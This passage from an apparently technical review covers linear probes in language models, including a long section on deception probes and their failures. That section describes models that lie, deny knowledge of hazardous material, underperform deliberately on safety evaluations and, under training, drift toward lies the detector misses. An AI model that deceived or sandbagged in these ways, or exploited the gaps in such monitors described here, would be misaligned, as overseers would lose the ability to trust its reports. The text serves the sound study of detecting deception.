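| Headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

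The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. A nonlinear probe with 256 hidden units did little better than the linear probe and sometimes worse, which suggests that the information was available linearly.

Gurnee and Tegmark raise an objection to their own map. The model might store only which country a place is in, with one direction per country. A probe could then give each country's direction a weight equal to that country's average latitude and predict latitude well, although the geography would have come entirely from the labels. To test for this, they withheld one country at a time from the probe's training data. For each place, they measured the share of all places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5. For Llama-2-70b, this error rose from 0.071 to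 0.164 when the country was withheld. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong spot. Date predictions worsened much less, with the error for historical figures rising only from 0.115 to 0.119 when a century was withheld. Gurnee and Tegmark call these results weak evidence that the model had learned the features itself, since it could also be storing membership of regions that cross national borders.

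Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, returned to two of these datasets with Llama-2-7b. An ordinary probe has a fixed target, such as the year $z$. Modell's method also chooses the target, looking for whichever function of the year the activations $x$ predict best:

$$\min_{f,\,w,\,b}\; \sum_i \left( f(z_i) - w^{\top} x_i - b \right)^2$$

The function $f$ must have mean zero and variance one, since otherwise a constant function would fit best. Penalties keep $f$ smooth and $w$ small. The method finds functions one at a time, each uncorrelated with those before it. Many functions could be read out linearly, some more accurately than the year or the coordinates themselves. Some combinations of these functions roughly distinguished the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, and others picked out individual US states.

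This makes the objection about regions more plausible, at least for the US, but it also makes the question less clear. If the model represents time as a curve that bends through several dimensions, "released in 1974" and "released in the 1970s" can both be linear readouts of the same curve, and there may be no fact about which of the two the model really stores.

According to Gurnee and Tegmark, Li and colleagues showed in 2022 that transformers trained to predict moves in the board game Othello learn explicit representations of the state of the game, and Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that these representations are linear. The linear result depended on labelling each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move, which the network tracks, rather than by whether it is black or white. Let $m = +1$ for the mover's own disc and $-1$ for the opponent's, and let $t = +1$ when Black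 is to move and $-1$ when White is. The disc is black exactly when $mt = +1$. If the activation stores $m$ and $t$ along separate directions, a linear probe can read $m$ perfectly, but no linear probe can read the colour, because black corresponds to two opposite corners of a square and white to the other two. A linear probe may therefore fail because the researcher chose the wrong variable.

### Control tasks

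Word identity is a confound in probing for parts of speech. Most occurrences of "the" are determiners and most occurrences of "walk" are verbs, so a probe that can identify the word could learn a lookup table from words to tags and score well even if the model had learned no grammar.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe could achieve in this way. For each word in the vocabulary, they drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random. They gave that tag to every occurrence of the word, so that "walk" might count as a preposition throughout the corpus. Then they trained the same kind of probe on the random tags. Since the tags have nothing to do with grammar, the probe can do well only by identifying words and memorising their tags. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.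 The model was ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, and these are the results for its first layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on real tags. The large nonlinear probe could have got nearly all of its accuracy from memorising, but the linear probe couldn't have. This is one of the main reasons to prefer linear probes, although the linear probe still memorised enough to score 71.2% on random tags. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, didn't reliably help.

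Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was less selective there (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe is more accurate on the first layer because the identity of each word is easier to read from it. If so, the layer with the higher accuracy doesn't necessarily represent grammar better.

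Later papers adopted the method. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds the same random-tag task for part-of-speech data in African languages, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, presents selectivity as the way to put a probe's accuracy in context. However, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but it always has the same tag in a control task, so the ideal solution is a lookup table with no learned parameters.

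A second criticism is that the control measures more than the probe's capacity to memorise. If it measured only that, accuracy on the random tags would be the same for any model. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this accuracy dropped substantially when the model had random weights. In Hewitt and Liang's own results, it rose from 71.2% on ELMo's first layer to 75.7% when they replaced ELMo's recurrent layers with untrained ones. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the model, and comparing it across models is risky.

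Control tasks are also hard to apply to probes that classify whole statements. They work because words recur, so a probe that memorises a word's tag in training can score well on that word in the test set. If each statement occurs only once and gets its own random label, every probe will score about 50% on new statements, so subtracting that score from the real accuracy adds no information. A useful control would have to attach the random labels to something that recurs, such as the city a statement mentions.

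### Untrained models and the effort a probe needs

The other standard baseline keeps the real labels and changes the model. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's trained recurrent layers and 96.3% on untrained ones, so training those layers added less than one percentage point. The untrained version still used ELMo's trained word vectors, so the result doesn't show that random weights alone are enough for high accuracy. The proposition about random features makes such a small gap less surprising.

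Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, argue that accuracy is the wrong quantity to compare, because it ignores how hard the probe had to work. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label probability $p$, sending that label costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. At first they have no probe, so Alice sends a small batch of labels at full price. Both then train the same probe on that batch and use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With $K$ possible labels and batches ending at examples $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, the total is

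$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples.

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and after the first 100 a probe gives every later label a probability of 0.9. Encoding the first 100 labels takes 100 bits and the other 900 take about 0.15 bits each, for a total of about 237 bits. If another property took 800 labels to reach the same level, the total would be about 830 bits. The two final probes would be equally accurate, but the second property would be much harder to extract.

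A nonlinear probe on ELMo's word vectors, which sit below its recurrent layers, predicted random tags more accurately (96.3%) than real ones (93.7%), so selectivity was negative. Description length was still shorter for the real tags (173 kilobits) than for the random ones (302 kilobits). On the first recurrent layer, the description lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. Voita and Titov repeated the test on the word vectors with ten probe settings. By their count, accuracy gave the wrong result in eight settings, while description length gave the right one in all ten.

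Description length also separated trained from untrained layers more clearly than accuracy did. In a second set of part-of-speech experiments, accuracy on the first recurrent layer was 97.8% with trained weights and 95.7% with random ones, while the description lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. However, description length only measures how regular the relation between activations and labels is, and the model may never use that relation.

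### Properties the model did not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) addressed this problem directly in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one version only on pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help, and another on an equal number of ordinary pairs. They then probed both for tense on separate sentences, where guessing gives 50%. For one typical network, probe accuracy was 82.8% after training on past-tense pairs and 82.9% after training on ordinary ones. The results were similar when they probed for whether the subject or object was singular.

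Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, the same network's scores for tense fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance. In a synthetic version, the network only had to compare the first letters of two strings, and Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" elsewhere in half of the strings at random. A probe could still detect the "c" at well above chance, although less well in smaller networks, which suggests that networks with spare capacity retain information the task doesn't require.

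Their networks were not transformers and their probes had a hidden layer, so the percentages don't carry over to linear probes on today's language models. A model trained to predict text of every kind can use tense, sentiment or geography somewhere, so it may be hard to find a property that was never useful in its training. For these models, the objection should instead be that a probe doesn't show whether the model uses the property when producing the answer that a researcher wants to explain.

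Belinkov later reviewed the method's promise and limitations in *Probing Classifiers* (2021). The limitation that matters most for explaining behaviour is that a probe can find information in the activations that the model doesn't use. Gurnee and Tegmark also acknowledge that a probe's good predictions don't imply that the model relies on what the probe found. A negative result can be more informative than a positive one. Ravichander and colleagues point out that if a model does its task just as well with a property suppressed, it didn't need the property. Testing this requires intervening on the model.

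### Tracing a probe's score

A newer approach traces the score back to the parts of the model's computation that produced it. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) adapted circuit tracing, a technique that breaks a model's output into contributions from sparse features. They replaced the model's multilayer perceptrons with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce a perceptron's output instead of their own input. Because sparse features replace the nonlinear parts, contributions can be followed along linear paths. Palit and colleagues followed them to a probe's score, $\theta^{\top} x$, instead of the next-token score usually used in circuit tracing. This gave them a list of features that made the probe fire on a given prompt.

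In Gemma-2-2B, two first-layer features carried most of the toxicity signal. One fires on insults to a person's intelligence or sanity, and the other on expletives and slurs. The most informative feature for sentiment was active on 87 of 100 prompts, almost equally on positive and negative ones, so it probably marks the text as a film review. One of the main features for truth fires on the names of cities and countries, and the dataset's false statements were often about geography. For reasoning, a feature that responds to phrases like "formal or casual" was active on 71 of the reasoning prompts and on none of the prompts that required only recall. Palit and colleagues treat these features as parts of the model's representation of each concept, but it seems at least as likely that the probes had learned quirks of their datasets, a possibility the researchers allow for in their limitations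 section.

Palit and colleagues also ablated features. On toxicity prompts, removing the features that contributed to the probe's score but not to the next token cut the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the token. Removing the features that contributed only to the token always changed the token and barely changed the score. They conclude that the model represents a concept and produces its output through separate mechanisms, but some separation was to be expected because they had chosen each set of features for contributing to one target and not the other. The separation was also weaker for truth. Removing the probe's features changed the token in 25% of cases, and in Llama-3.2-1B it left the truth score almost unchanged. The toxicity result fits the warning about unused information fairly well, since most of the probe's score could be removed without changing the next token.

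### Building a probe without training one

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, started from a hypothesis about how the model stores a sentence, and derived the probe from that. If an activation were just a sum of one vector per word, "the linguist will see the student" and "the student will see the linguist" would look the same. Their hypothesis, which goes back to Paul Smolensky's tensor product representations, is that the model binds each word (a filler) to its place in the sentence (a role):

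$$h = W\,\mathrm{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i r_i^{\top}\Big) + b$$

Here $f_i$ is the filler's vector, $r_i$ is the role's vector, $f_i r_i^{\top}$ is the matrix of all products of their entries, and $\mathrm{vec}$ lays the matrix out as one long vector. Let "linguist" be $(1,0)$ and "student" $(0,1)$, and let subject be $(1,0)$ and object $(0,1)$. Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

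The first column contains the subject. Reading it gives $(1,0)$, the linguist, for the first sentence and $(0,1)$, the student, for the second.

Zhang and McCoy fitted $W$, $b$ and the filler and role vectors to the activations of several models on sentences of this form, with 77 occupations and 5 verbs. They then derived a probe for the subject algebraically, without training it as a classifier. The probe approximately inverts $W$, picks out the subject role, and compares the result with each filler's vector. All three steps are linear, so the probe is linear. These constructed probes were nearly as accurate as trained ones. In small recurrent networks that copied or reversed strings of digits, they also did badly at the same positions as trained probes.

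This is better evidence about structure than a probe's accuracy alone, because the formula has to reproduce the activation as well as the label. It amounts to the reverse test of Kutluozen and colleagues, applied to sentences whose content is fully known. The formula explained over 90% of the variance in three models built to produce sentence embeddings. For the three language models, which included Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, Zhang and McCoy report only that it explained over 60%. Only the three words varied, so whatever the formula missed must come from interactions between the words or from an imperfect fit. Sentences with a looser structure would be a harder test, because someone would first have to decide what the roles are.

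## Truth and deception probes on data they were not trained on

Lies are a hard test of whether a probe has found a concept or only something that accompanied it in the training examples, because nobody can collect examples of every kind of lie in advance. A model may make a false statement about a city, conceal a trade, agree insincerely or deny knowing something. Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) define a lie in *Liars' Bench* as a statement that the model believes to be false. They take the model's belief to be whatever it consistently asserts when it has no reason to lie, so an honest mistake doesn't count.

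### Training on instructed dishonesty

Many deception probes are trained on pairs of instructions, a method used in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) and described step by step in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026). A researcher writes a simple fact into the model's reply twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researcher then trains a logistic regression to predict, from the activations on the reply, which instruction preceded it. The last five tokens are left out, so the training text might stop at "The blue whale is the", before "largest". Both replies in a pair contain the same words, so the probe can't tell them apart by their wording or truth.

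Natarajan and colleagues report that a probe trained on one-line facts reached AUROCs above 0.96 on responses in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation. This transfer to strategic deception is good evidence that the direction is not just a quirk of the training sentences. However, the probe also flagged some completely honest responses as deceptive.

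This recipe labels each example by the instruction the model received, but a model told to lie may still answer truthfully. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) trained similar probes on answers that Gemma 3 models wrote themselves. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model had given the correct answer despite the instruction. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the probe separated real lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 1.000, and it separated correct answers given under the lying instruction from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.998. The probe therefore detects the instruction, or perhaps an intention that the instruction creates, whether or not the model lies. Kumar thinks the results favour the first explanation.

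### Falsehood and negation

Probes trained on true and false statements don't depend on instructions, but they have a different confound. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on a well-known set of statements misclassified the negations of those statements. An invented example shows how this can happen. Let $t$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, let $p$ be $+1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one, and let the activation be $(t, 2tp)$.

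| Statement | Activation | Score on $(2, 4)$ | Score on $(2, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France." | $(1, 2)$ | 10 | 2 |
| "Paris is in Spain." | $(-1, -2)$ | −10 | −2 |
| "Paris is not in Spain." | $(1, -2)$ | −6 | 2 |
| "Paris is not in France." | $(-1, 2)$ | 6 | −2 |

Using only the affirmative statements gives a difference of means of $(2, 4)$, which classifies both of them correctly but both negations incorrectly, because the second coordinate represents whether the city and country match, regardless of the word "not". Using all four statements gives a difference of means of $(2, 0)$, and every score has the right sign.

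In *Truth Is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler reported two truth-related directions in language models. One tracks truth in both affirmative and negated statements, while the other reverses sign when a statement is negated. To handle this, they train on both kinds of statement and classify in a two-dimensional space that separates truth from negation.

A two-dimensional probe does little better than ordinary logistic regression on lies that have nothing to do with negation. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested both on lies by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, with the two-dimensional probe reading a layer two thirds of the way up the model. On a version of the model fine-tuned to conceal the user's gender, the two-dimensional probe scored 0.61 and logistic regression scored 0.56. On false denials of hazardous knowledge, they scored 0.15 and 0.13 respectively.

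### Five kinds of truth

Truth probes transfer better between some kinds of truth and lies than others. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) built sets of five kinds of true and false statements: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one kind scored above 0.95 on that kind and transferred well to the other four.

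The probes failed on two other sets. To collect sycophantic lies, Ying and colleagues asked the model a science or mathematics question, first with no further context and then on behalf of a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. They counted a response as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer and as honest if it kept its own. The other set began with an instruction to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues counted true statements in this set as lies because the user would expect false ones.

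Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored about 0.55 on both sets. On the second set, that fits neither a probe for literal truth, which should score near 0, nor a probe for honesty toward the user, which should score near 1.

A single probe trained on all the datasets together again scored high on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist but that training on one kind of truth doesn't find them. But a joint probe can also succeed when each kind of truth has its own unrelated direction. Suppose true and false statements about geography have activations $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, while true and false flattering replies have activations $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. A probe trained on geography gives every flattering reply a score of zero, so its AUROC there is 0.5. The joint direction $(1, 1)$ classifies both sets perfectly, although it is the sum of two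 unrelated directions. Ying and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why the general direction failed to steer the model toward correct answers. They also tested the joint probe on held-out examples of the same kinds of lies it was trained on, and they warn that even a broadly trained detector may miss new kinds of deception.

They also found a measure that accounts for nearly all the successes and failures. For two probe directions $w_A$ and $w_B$ it is

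$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{\top} \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top} \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top} \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. It predicted AUROC on new data with an $R^2$ of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine between the directions. The two can disagree completely. If the first coordinate has variance 100, the second has variance 1 and they are uncorrelated, then $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$ have an ordinary cosine of $-0.8$ but a weighted one of about 0.83, because only the first coordinate varies enough to affect the scores much.

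The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If $w_B$ was trained on that data and classifies it almost perfectly, any probe whose scores correlate with those of $w_B$ will classify it well too. The measure is therefore useful for explaining a failure, but it requires a probe trained on labelled examples of the new kind of lie, so developers can't use it to predict failures on kinds of lies for which nobody has collected examples.

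Training a model to be an assistant may make sycophantic lies harder to detect. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 on these lies in the 70-billion-parameter Llama base model and 0.62 in the chat version. Scores also dropped from base to chat in the other Llama models they tested.

### Changes of style

A probe can fail when only the tone of the answers changes. Kumar asked Gemma 3 models to answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a robot and a child, and scored the answers with probes trained on plain answers. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the mean AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.485. When Kumar added answers in four of the styles to the training data, the new probe reached 0.983 on the other four.

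That looks like a repair from guessing to near perfection, but the new probe also read a different layer. On the four unseen styles, the scores were:

| Training data | Layer | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 27 | 0.485 |
| Plain answers | 34 | 0.921 |
| Plain answers and four styles | 34 | 0.983 |

Most of the improvement came from changing the layer. Adding the extra styles also helped, most of all on sarcastic answers, where the score rose from 0.793 to 0.932. Probes at both layers were almost perfect on plain answers, so a developer with only plain answers would have had little reason to prefer layer 34.

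Adding styles doesn't settle what the probe detects, because the examples are still labelled by the instruction the model was given. The same kind of probe did worse when Kumar applied it to MASK, a benchmark of answers that contradict what the model says it believes when it isn't pressured to lie. The 27-billion-parameter model's probe scored 0.147, which means it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. On average, retraining probes at the layers that worked best on the target data barely changed how well they transferred.

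### Lying in character

Role-play exposes another correlate of truth, which is whether the model is following its instructions. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer factual questions as 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. For every question, they also collected a true answer from the model as an ordinary assistant, and they counted a character's answer as a lie if it contradicted that one.

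They tested eight published probes, along with one of their own. At first the true answers followed an ordinary system prompt and the false ones followed the character's prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. They then placed both answers after the character's prompt. A separate test measured compliance directly. It asked, for instance, for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to rank "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, as more truthful than "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

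| What the probe was trained on | Different prompts | Same prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after an honest or a dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false facts, some negated, in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same request | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
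| Facts, plus prompts that demand the wrong answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last row shows the new probe. Its perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising because von Klinski and colleagues included conflicts between truth and instructions in its training data. Its score on the characters is more impressive, since the training data contained no characters.

All the other probes in the table scored below 0.5 on the compliance test, but compliance can't explain all the failures. The probe with the worst compliance score, 0.032, was the most accurate of the published probes when both answers followed the same prompt. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the compliance test and two similar ones, but only 0.171 on the characters. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably more confounds to find.

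It's also debatable whether these answers are lies. Someone who asks a model to play a flat-earther isn't deceived when it does, and Natarajan and colleagues point out that developers would prefer a probe that doesn't flag harmless role-play. Von Klinski and colleagues reply that the user sees the same false claim either way. A probe that doesn't flag the character's false answers may be doing what its developer wants, but one that scores 0.328 tends to rank the true answers as more deceptive than the false ones.

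### False denials of knowledge

*Liars' Bench* contains 72,863 lies and honest responses in seven datasets, written by the four open-weight models it tests. In the dataset that is hardest for probes, a model in a harmful context must say whether it knows the answer to a question about hazardous material. A denial counts as a lie if the model has shown elsewhere that it knows the answer. The benchmark's probe for Llama-3.3-70B, trained on instructed pairs, scored 0.12 on this dataset.

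Moustafa and colleagues trained five types of probe on other lies and tested them on the same kind of denial by Mistral, where they scored between 0.12 and 0.19. A probe trained on half of the test dataset and tested on the rest scored about 0.95, although it read a follow-up question rather than the original reply. Using SAE features didn't improve the results in Gemma-2-27B, where logistic regression scored 0.31 on them and 0.35 on the ordinary activations.

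An AUROC of 0.12 means that the probe responds strongly to a difference between the two groups, but with the wrong sign. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) identified an obvious candidate, which is whether the answer denies knowledge. In the Llama data, 125 of the 139 lies do, compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. A rule that labels every denial a lie gets an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. They also scored the dataset with 1,000 random directions, and the central 95% of the resulting AUROCs extended up to 0.926. An AUROC of 0.9 on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents deception.

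To rule out differences in wording, Al Zami and colleagues kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." In the Llama data, this left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. They then built a direction for whether the model knows the answer, rather than whether it is lying. Claude Opus wrote 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places, and the researchers placed the same denials after every question. The direction is the difference of means between denials after answerable questions and denials after unanswerable ones. They compared it with directions computed from deceptive and honest personas. For Qwen and Gemma, they had to reconstruct a similar set of matching replies.

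| Model | Knowledge direction | Best persona direction | Upper end of the range for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.793 | 0.721 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.840 | 0.784 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.550 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.585 | 0.624 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction clearly beat random directions on two models and narrowly beat them on Qwen, but it failed on Gemma, where the test had only 34 lies. The lies and the honest denials still answer different questions, so differences in topic could account for part of the result. On Llama, an ordinary probe trained on instructed pairs and read at the same layer did about as well (0.779). When the knowledge direction was built and read inside models fine-tuned to deny knowing the user's gender, it scored 0.861 on Llama, a little above the random range, but 0.440 on Mistral.

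### One probe for each kind of lie

Natarajan and colleagues gave up on a universal detector because probes had failed to transfer. They trained probes for Gemma 2 9B with many pairs of instructions, 16 of which described particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in scores, while the layer, the facts and the choice of tokens each explained less than 3%. On ten test datasets, the probe trained with generic honest and deceptive instructions averaged 0.689, and the best single alternative averaged 0.721. Choosing the best deception-specific probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

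The last figure is an upper limit, because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the test scores. Taking the best of many probes raises the score even if the differences between them are unrelated to kinds of deception. Further experiments on synthetic data suggest that someone who knows the kind of lie in advance could get some of the gain. Even the best probes sometimes did poorly, scoring 0.657 on deliberate underperformance and 0.697 on one set of lies told under pressure. Probes trained on the evaluation datasets scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Instructions evidently can't replace examples of the actual lie, though probes trained on such examples may also be using quirks of the dataset.

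Al Zami and colleagues took the opposite approach and derived a single direction from a wide range of role-played personas. On Llama, its average AUROC across datasets was 0.916, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on one dataset and tested on the others. It also outperformed such probes on Mistral and Gemma. On Qwen it scored lower than they did, 0.453 compared with 0.559, and getting Qwen to play the roles more faithfully didn't solve the problem. On Llama, most of the direction's advantage over a probe trained on all the other datasets together came from the denials of knowledge. With those left out, the probe scored 0.915 and the persona direction 0.917.

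### Thresholds and rare lies

These comparisons use AUROC, but anyone running a detector has to choose a threshold. On the denials of knowledge, an ordinary probe at Llama's middle layer had an AUROC of 0.936. With the threshold set to flag 1% of answers to everyday requests, it flagged none of the 139 lies. This can happen when a new setting lowers the scores of lies and honest answers together, which preserves their order but puts nearly all of them below the threshold. Setting the threshold on each dataset's own honest answers is fairer, but even then the best detector Al Zami and colleagues tested caught only 47% of Llama's lies at a 1% false-positive rate.

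Despite its AUROC of 0.979, the falsification probe in *AgentDecept* caught only 7 of 37 positive transcripts at a 1% false-positive rate and 21 at 2%. At 5% it caught all 37. But the false-positive rates are per neutral turn and the catch rates are per transcript, and the benchmark's transcripts average 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, an honest transcript of that length would set off at least one with probability

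$$1 - (1 - f)^{16}$$

where $f$ is the rate per turn. That is 15% at $f = 0.01$, 28% at 0.02 and 56% at 0.05. The setting that catches every lie would flag more than half of the honest transcripts. The probe also read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash while that model processed transcripts written by Gemini, so it could detect a contradiction in the text but not anything that Gemini knew and left unsaid.

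Rare lies make false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose that 1 conversation in 1,000 contains a lie, and that a probe catches 60% of the lies and flags 1% of honest conversations. (All three rates are invented.) In 100,000 conversations there are 100 lies. The probe catches 60 of them and flags 999 honest conversations, so fewer than 6% of its alarms are correct. In general, if $r$ is the share of conversations with a lie, $c$ the catch rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of correct alarms is

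$$\frac{rc}{rc + (1-r)f}$$

For half the alarms to be correct at the same catch rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.06%. If 1 conversation in 10 contained a lie, 87% of the original probe's alarms would be correct. A benchmark with equal numbers of lies and honest answers doesn't show how much the share of correct alarms depends on how common lies are. The probe could still be useful for choosing which conversations to read, since the 1,059 it flags would include 60 of the 100 lies.

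*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) studies using a probe in this way during training. Responses that the probe flags go to an expensive, reliable labeller. The rest go to a cheap labeller, which is simulated as preferring lies that the probe has missed. In the simulation, the labels favour the truth over a lie 88% of the time if the probe flags the lie and 27% if it doesn't. With a probe that catches 99% of lies, about 87% of the labels therefore favour the truth, compared with about 64% for a probe that catches 60%.

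Catching most deceptive responses requires a low threshold, so a change in the data can produce many false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that training the probe on one dataset and using it to label another could raise the false-positive rate to impractical levels. If the probe flags most honest responses, the expensive labeller has to read almost every response.

Even when the two datasets matched and the threshold was set to catch 99% of lies, undetected lies made up 14% of responses from the largest trained model, which had 405 billion parameters, and 34% from the smallest. If the probe had still missed only 1% of lies, undetected lies would have made up only 1% of responses even from a model that always lied. Training against the labels evidently moved the models toward lies that the probe missed.

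### Asking a model to judge

Instead of using a probe, one can have a language model read the transcript and decide whether it contains a lie. Al Zami and colleagues report that such a judge was the strongest detector overall in *Liars' Bench* but couldn't detect the false denials of knowledge. A judge can compare a claim with known facts or with something earlier in the conversation, but "I do not know the answer" reads the same whether or not it's true. A probe has an advantage here in principle, but the results on identical denials show that the advantage is so far modest and depends on the model.

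Judges do well when the evidence is in the text. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained Qwen models to lie and checked that the models still held the beliefs they denied. According to Al Zami and colleagues, detectors that read activations got much worse on these models, while a judge that could read the models' written reasoning still did well. The labels in *AgentDecept* come from a language model that checks each report against a record of what the agent did. A probe's score there measures agreement with that judge, so it can't show whether probes or judges are better at detecting deception by agents.

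Aletheia's Quest, a 2026 lie-detection competition, compared detectors on models fine-tuned or prompted to lie. Among entries with access to the models' internals, the winner used the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript. On the eight datasets that Al Zami and colleagues could read, the sum of their persona and knowledge directions averaged 0.657, which would have ranked 16th of 30. An ordinary probe trained on instructed pairs averaged 0.784, which would have ranked fifth.

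## Removing or adding a probe's direction to test whether the model uses it

A probe can succeed on information that the model ignores. Such a probe can still be a useful lie detector, but explaining why the model lied requires knowing whether the model uses the probe's direction. To test this, researchers change the activation along that direction while the model runs and see how the output changes.

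For an activation $x$ and a direction $v$ of length 1, ablation computes

$$x' = x - (x \cdot v)\,v$$

Steering computes $x' = x + \alpha v$, as before. For example, let $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $x = (3, 1)$, so that $x \cdot v = 2.6$. Ablation gives $(1.44, -1.08)$, whose dot product with $v$ is 0. Steering with $\alpha = 5$ gives $(6, 5)$, whose dot product with $v$ is 7.6. Both operations leave the component of $x$ perpendicular to $v$ unchanged. Ablation tests whether the model does worse without the direction, and steering tests whether a change along it can alter the output.

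### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used ablation to test which grammatical properties BERT, an early transformer, uses to predict missing words. Ablating one direction is rarely enough, because a new probe can often find the same property along another. They therefore trained a linear classifier for the property, removed its directions, and repeated this on the remaining activations until a new classifier did barely better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from what was left.

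This can remove hundreds of directions, which would damage the predictions no matter what they represented. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions. The table shows their results for BERT's last layer when the word to be predicted was visible in the input. With no directions removed, BERT got 94% of the words right.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
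|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Parts of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Parts of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Phrase starts | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Phrase ends | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

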